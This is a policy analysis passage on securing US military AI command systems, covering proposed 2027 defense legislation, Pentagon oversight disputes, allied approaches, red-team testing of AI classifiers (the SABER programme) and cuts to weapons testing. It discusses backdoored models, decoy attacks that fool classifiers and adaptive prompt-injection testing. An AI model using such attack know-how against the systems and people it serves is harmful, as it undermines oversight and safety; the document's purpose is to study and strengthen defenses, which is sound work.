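The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* noted in July that the date for the supplier update had passed. Another, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, drew attention in August to the coming report on AI security. Neither establishes whether the department delivered the documents. It may have delivered them privately, since reports to the armed services committees often remain unpublished, sometimes for good reason, as a list of gaps in the Pentagon's AI security would be useful to Russia.

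Thousands of people in the department and its suppliers would have to follow the policy, so a finished version would be hard to hide unless it was classified. Section 1513 sets a deadline only for the update, not for the framework or the change to procurement rules, so the department could meet every deadline in that section without placing any new obligations on contractors.

The *Accelerated Mission Software* instruction of September 2026 requires each part of the department to set risk requirements for every AI-enabled capability, check its performance before deployment, and keep checking it during operation, Harper reports. It also seeks contractual guarantees that suppliers of approved AI development tools will not train public models on government data or prompts.

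### The fiscal 2027 act

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 8 December, both chambers released new versions but still had differences to settle (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The provisions below are therefore proposals.

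The most important proposal for command systems is a programme for reporting AI incidents, which a House subcommittee put forward in May. Under the original text in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, incidents would include near misses and any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or seriously degrades a mission. Staff would also report exploitable weaknesses that nobody has yet used.

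People could report a problem without first proving an attack. This is a strength because an analyst who finds tanks labelled as lorries may not know for weeks whether the cause is a backdoor, a bad update or snowy weather. One official would collect the reports, look for patterns and warn others. Soldiers, civilians and contractors who reported in good faith would be protected from retaliation.

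The official would decide whether each case needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, somebody would have to confirm that the planned fixes were in place "before continued operational use". Under a strict reading, this requirement could take a classifier out of service during a battle. A commander who feared this might be slow to report a problem, even if the law prohibited retaliation. A temporary exception for units in combat, with a person checking the output, might lead to more honest reports.

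Another proposal in the same text would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, which describes much of the decision support in Maven and NGC2. The updated rules would address testing, human involvement, records for auditors, and quick rechecks after changes. A further section would create a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster. The two proposals could work together if the checks are automated, but they could easily conflict.

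Both chambers have also looked at who is in charge of cybersecurity. The House subcommittee wanted a review that would name one official accountable for the department's networks. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks. Clear responsibility would especially help with AI systems, because the model, server, data and radio link may each belong to a different office.

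The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for tools that automatically manage the security of data in AI systems. It also keeps a section from the May text on hardening weapon platforms against cyberattack. The May version of that section would have required the department to study feeding the platforms' monitoring data into command and control systems.

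A bill by senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would impose further requirements on companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model. They would also have to certify every 90 days that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete. These reports might be the only warning for an army that relies on hosted models it cannot inspect. But the threshold would exclude many of the smaller companies that build applications for NGC2, whose contracts are worth far less.

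Gillibrand had already introduced a separate bill in June on secure and accountable military use of AI, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026).

### The dispute over speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treats slowness as the greater danger. It tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and creates a Barrier Removal Board to target "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities", as Lawfare quotes it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, reports that the strategy also calls for an "AI first" force and sets new development timelines. Army leaders make a similar case, as Ellis did when defending the practice of checking NGC2's software while building it.

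The case for faster approval is partly about security, because slow approval delays patches, and soldiers who wait too long for an official tool may turn to an unofficial one. The other argument is that a headquarters slower than its opponent loses soldiers.

Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", and that this could be catastrophic for national security. GAO found that the Pentagon's AI office had a forum for resolving problems with responsible AI but had not defined the members' roles or how often they should meet. The office also had no workable plan to address its shortage of suitable staff. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO argues that responsible development helps troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence.

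The Pentagon and Congress disagree less about cybersecurity than about other kinds of safety. Lawfare notes that they appear to agree on it, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it "securely" and section 1512 requires a security policy. Lawfare is more doubtful about the model assessment framework, which may focus less on safety than the act's wording implies.

The strategy also requires models free of supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military use. Critics have good reasons to debate this requirement, but removing a contract restriction does not by itself make a model easier to hack. The effect on whether models remain available may be larger. According to an article on Mondaq, NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. Ending an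 agreement could leave a unit without its model.

Much of the dispute is about which safeguards an army can add later. Engineers can patch an application after a unit starts using it, so an army can reasonably accept some flaws at first. Access control, logging and records of training data are much harder to add afterwards, so they should come first even when the army is in a hurry.

NGC2 roughly fits this pattern. According to Garciga, teams quickly fixed many of the prototype's flaws but took longer to add proper access control, which engineers had not built in from the start.

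### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive. It applies across the ministry and requires senior officers with specific responsibility for AI. It builds on principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The directive covers ethics, safety and security together, whereas the American tailoring guide covers only cybersecurity and refers readers elsewhere for the other subjects. The British approach seems better suited to a backdoored classifier, which is both a performance problem and a security problem.

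The two countries also differ in who accepts the risk. In 2023 the British ministry began replacing formal security accreditation with Secure by Design, which makes programme owners accountable for cyber risk throughout a programme's life. An American programme still needs the agreement of an authorising official. Programme owners know their systems best, and under the British approach they cannot leave security to others. But they also have deadlines to meet, and they seem unlikely to write a memo as blunt as Chiulli's about their own prototypes.

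NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, is much more general. Its six principles of responsible use include reliability, which requires testing for safety, security and robustness within a defined use throughout a system's life, and governability, which includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO leaves most of the detailed approval of national systems to its members. That matters more now that NATO's operational command has bought its own version of Maven, because if one ally feeds poorly checked data into a shared picture, the others receive it too. An American authorisation to operate gives no assurance about another country's sensors.

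In a 2021 paper to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons, China called on governments to manage military AI according to categories and levels, keep weapons under human control, and avoid using immature technology that could have serious consequences. These are as much recommendations to other states as commitments by China. The People's Liberation Army does not appear to publish anything comparable to the American tables of controls, so outsiders cannot tell how it decides that a command system is secure enough to use.

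## Testing command systems by attacking them

An authorisation to operate is based mostly on evidence that safeguards exist. To learn whether they work, an army needs a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission.

In an ordinary penetration test, the testers look for a way into the system and report how far they got. They might show that a stolen password let them change the labels on a classifier's training images. The division then knows it has to protect those images, but not whether the changed labels would have affected any order. A few bad labels might make no difference to the classifier, or an officer might notice its mistakes. A system can also pass the test and still be easy to fool, because an enemy can deceive it with decoys without breaking in.

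A red team testing an AI command system traces the effects of a change in the data or the model through to the commander's decision. In a hypothetical test, the red team paints tanks so that the classifier reads them as lorries, which works in 80% of trials. Another sensor corrects the error in 10% of those cases, and the false lorry stays on the shared map in the other 90%. The planning software then changes its recommendation half the time, and the officer approves the changed plan 60% of the time. The attack therefore alters an order in about 22% of trials (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6).

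A test of the classifier alone would have given 80%. The longer test also shows which repair is worth making. If extra sensor checks cut the 90% to 30%, the attack alters an order in only about 7% of trials, even though the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian manages SABER, DARPA's programme on attacks against battlefield AI. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said that work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model". A diagram in Bastian's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) marks eight places to attack, including the scenery that sensors film, the sensors, the links that carry their data, the database, and the model in training and in use.

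### How to run a sound test

The testers and the system's owner first agree on what access the attacker has. SABER plans to use four levels: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box, and hidden-box, which presumably means that the attacker cannot even query the model. If the red team starts with a stolen account, it can spend its time testing what damage an intruder could do instead of trying to steal the account. The final report has to state the attacker's starting access, because white-box results are weak evidence of what an enemy with only decoys could do.

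They also choose the mission measure in advance, so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards. It might be the share of fire missions ordered against the right target, or the minutes from a sighting to a correct order. One measure is rarely enough. For example, a casualty count alone would have missed one of the attacks in the StarCraft experiments. Recovery time is also worth recording, since recovery from the loss of critical functions is one of the cyber resilience aims of DTE&A, the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development.

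Next comes a baseline without any attack. Officers make mistakes without an enemy's help, and the red team should not get credit for them.

A single failure proves little, so testers have to repeat the trials. Suppose staffs choose the wrong target in 2 of 20 trials without an attack and in 7 of 20 with one. If the attack had no effect, chance would still produce at least that many more errors under attack about 6% of the time. With 40 trials of each kind and the same error rates, that probability drops below 1%. No army can afford 80 full exercises, but testers can run most trials in an hour at a desk with recorded data. Staffs remember a battle they have already fought, so the testers need several versions of it and should choose at random which ones to attack.

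The attackers also have to adapt, as they did in the prompt-injection tests by Nasr and colleagues. After each round, they should learn which attacks the defenders caught and try to get around those defences. In some trials, the staff should not know that an attack is under way, because the soldiers at Ivy Mass mistook a subtle attack for a fault. In those trials, an umpire must be able to stop a false order before it reaches a loaded gun.

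Finally, the team tests again after each model update. It can store its successful attacks and rerun them automatically on every new version, which takes little effort but covers only old attacks. A new training set or a new role for the model justifies new attacks by human testers. US policy lags behind this practice. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including repeated rounds of tests and steady feedback from users. The department fully agreed with seven, but by August 2026 it had addressed none of the 13, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

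### SABER

Researchers have known since 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its answers. Most demonstrations since then have taken place under controlled conditions. RAND's test of printed patches in the desert was a partial exception, but it tested detection models rather than a military unit at work. DARPA says on its *SABER* page that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

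SABER is meant to build a model red team that can assess AI systems where soldiers would use them. An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), focused on defences against deceptive inputs and tools for evaluating those defences. SABER's red team will share what it learns with the owners of the systems it attacks, but the programme is not meant to develop defences.

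The programme combines physical attacks, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare. The team may use any method of attack, as long as the harm comes through the AI. For example, it may hack a camera to corrupt the images a model receives, but jamming a radio alone would not count. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

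The first exercise tests a self-driving ground vehicle, and the main measure is its average speed. The second tests a drone, and the main measure is how often it completes a reconnaissance or strike mission. Bastian's slides score the red team as follows:

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a common scale, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 8 under attack, P is 0.4. With T at 0.5, C at 0.3 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 2.5.

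DARPA wants R to rise by 40% over the baseline by the fourth experiment of each exercise. But if the team in this example cut T to 0.1 by preparing the same attack faster, R would rise by a third even though the vehicle drove as fast as before. The score suits DARPA's aim of building a better red team, but a commander deciding whether to trust the vehicle would learn more from P alone.

SABER will be of limited use for testing command systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and cyberattacks on command and control nodes from the program. The work on image recognition should apply to classifiers like those in Maven, and the exercises will also measure how attacks affect the decisions of a person supervising the machine. But software that proposes a course of action and agents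 that read intercepted reports will need separate tests. Army Cyber Command has assessed NGC2's defences, but it has not said whether it followed the effects of an attack through to an officer's decision.

### SABER's schedule and results

DARPA planned to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from 1 February 2026. According to contract-tracking sites, Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million (BidPulsar) and BAE Systems received up to $3.9 million for work that runs until 31 January 2028 (HigherGov). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

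The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for the vehicle, nine for the drone and two for writing up the lessons. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. If the schedule started in February 2026, three of the four vehicle experiments should have taken place by the end of November.

No results appear to be public. Participants in the events need a Secret clearance, and DARPA has to approve anything they want to publish, so outsiders may never see most of the findings.

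### What operational testers have found

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, independently checks for the Pentagon whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, assessed whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would face. It judged that six could, two partly could and four could not. The failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities.

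That is better than the previous nine years, when 40 of 132 systems (30%) passed, but it is weak evidence of progress. The office tests different systems each year, and even if the true pass rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would pass about 12% of the time by chance.

According to the report, 16 of the 26 tests that DOT&E reviewed were adequate, six were partly adequate and four were inadequate. Networks or subsystems were sometimes off-limits to cyber testing. There can be good reasons for this, such as troops using a network for real work, but an enemy would not observe the same limits. In 10 of 28 system reports, the office had too little data from early testing and fielding for a full assessment. An army that fields software quickly, as the US Army is doing with NGC2, should expect more of these gaps.

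Testing of command systems also has gaps. DOT&E had too little data on the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the collection of systems that Cyber Command uses for its own operations, to judge how well missions would hold up under cyberattack. It advised Cyber Command to test the systems regularly. DOT&E's *Global Command & Control System* entry reports that the operational test of a new version of the joint forces' existing command software was delayed by a year because the version was not ready. The 2025 report's Army chapter covers an older command-post system but not NGC2, perhaps because NGC2 was still a prototype.

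In October 2018, GAO reported that testers had routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers gained access to a system within an hour and full control of it within a day. In its fiscal 2018 report, DOT&E said its red teams were finding military networks harder to breach (Edwards, 2019, *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*), but estimated that defences were not improving faster than attackers.

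### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut staff. He expected to save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, although only 106 of the 126 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* gives a different count of the earlier staff, about 94 people, including military personnel.

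GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery in authorised posts. Civilian posts were back up to 45 by January 2026, and the group that assesses cybersecurity went from 10 posts to five and then back up to nine. Some of these posts may still be empty, and new testers need time to learn how to attack a command system.

The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had ended or merged with others, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. Fast-track programmes are a bigger worry for AI systems. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to the lawmakers' letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some tests.

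GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Remaining staff took on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and the office had gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare. The end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff also lost secure rooms for classified work. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The warnings are plausible, because following an attack through to a commander's decision takes more expertise than scanning for missing patches. But they came from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and they don't identify a particular flaw that went undetected.

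The cuts also affect SABER, because DARPA names DOT&E first among the organisations it hopes will take over the programme's results. If the office has not rebuilt its staff by 2028, it may have too few people to use the method often.

### What a passed test leaves open

No test of this kind can show that a model has no backdoor. If the trigger were equally likely to be any of a million patterns and the red team tried 10,000 of them, it would have a 1% chance of finding the right one. The real number of possible triggers is far larger, so the same number of tries would have a much lower chance of success.

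A clean result also covers only the methods the team tried. If 60 attempts with painted tanks all fail, the true success rate of that attack could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. Those attempts don't test false radio traffic or an edited database. A foreign intelligence service can also work on one system for years, while each SABER event lasts about a week.

Much of what testers find is secret. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a proactive measure to improve operational security, according to POGO, a watchdog group. POGO found that the files were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses. The law requires an unclassified version of each report, and the lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore them.

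There are good reasons to keep some results secret, but without any figures, Congress and allies cannot tell whether a system withstood a serious attack or was never properly tested. The Pentagon could publish what access the red team had and the share of trials in which an attack changed an order, without describing how the attacks worked.
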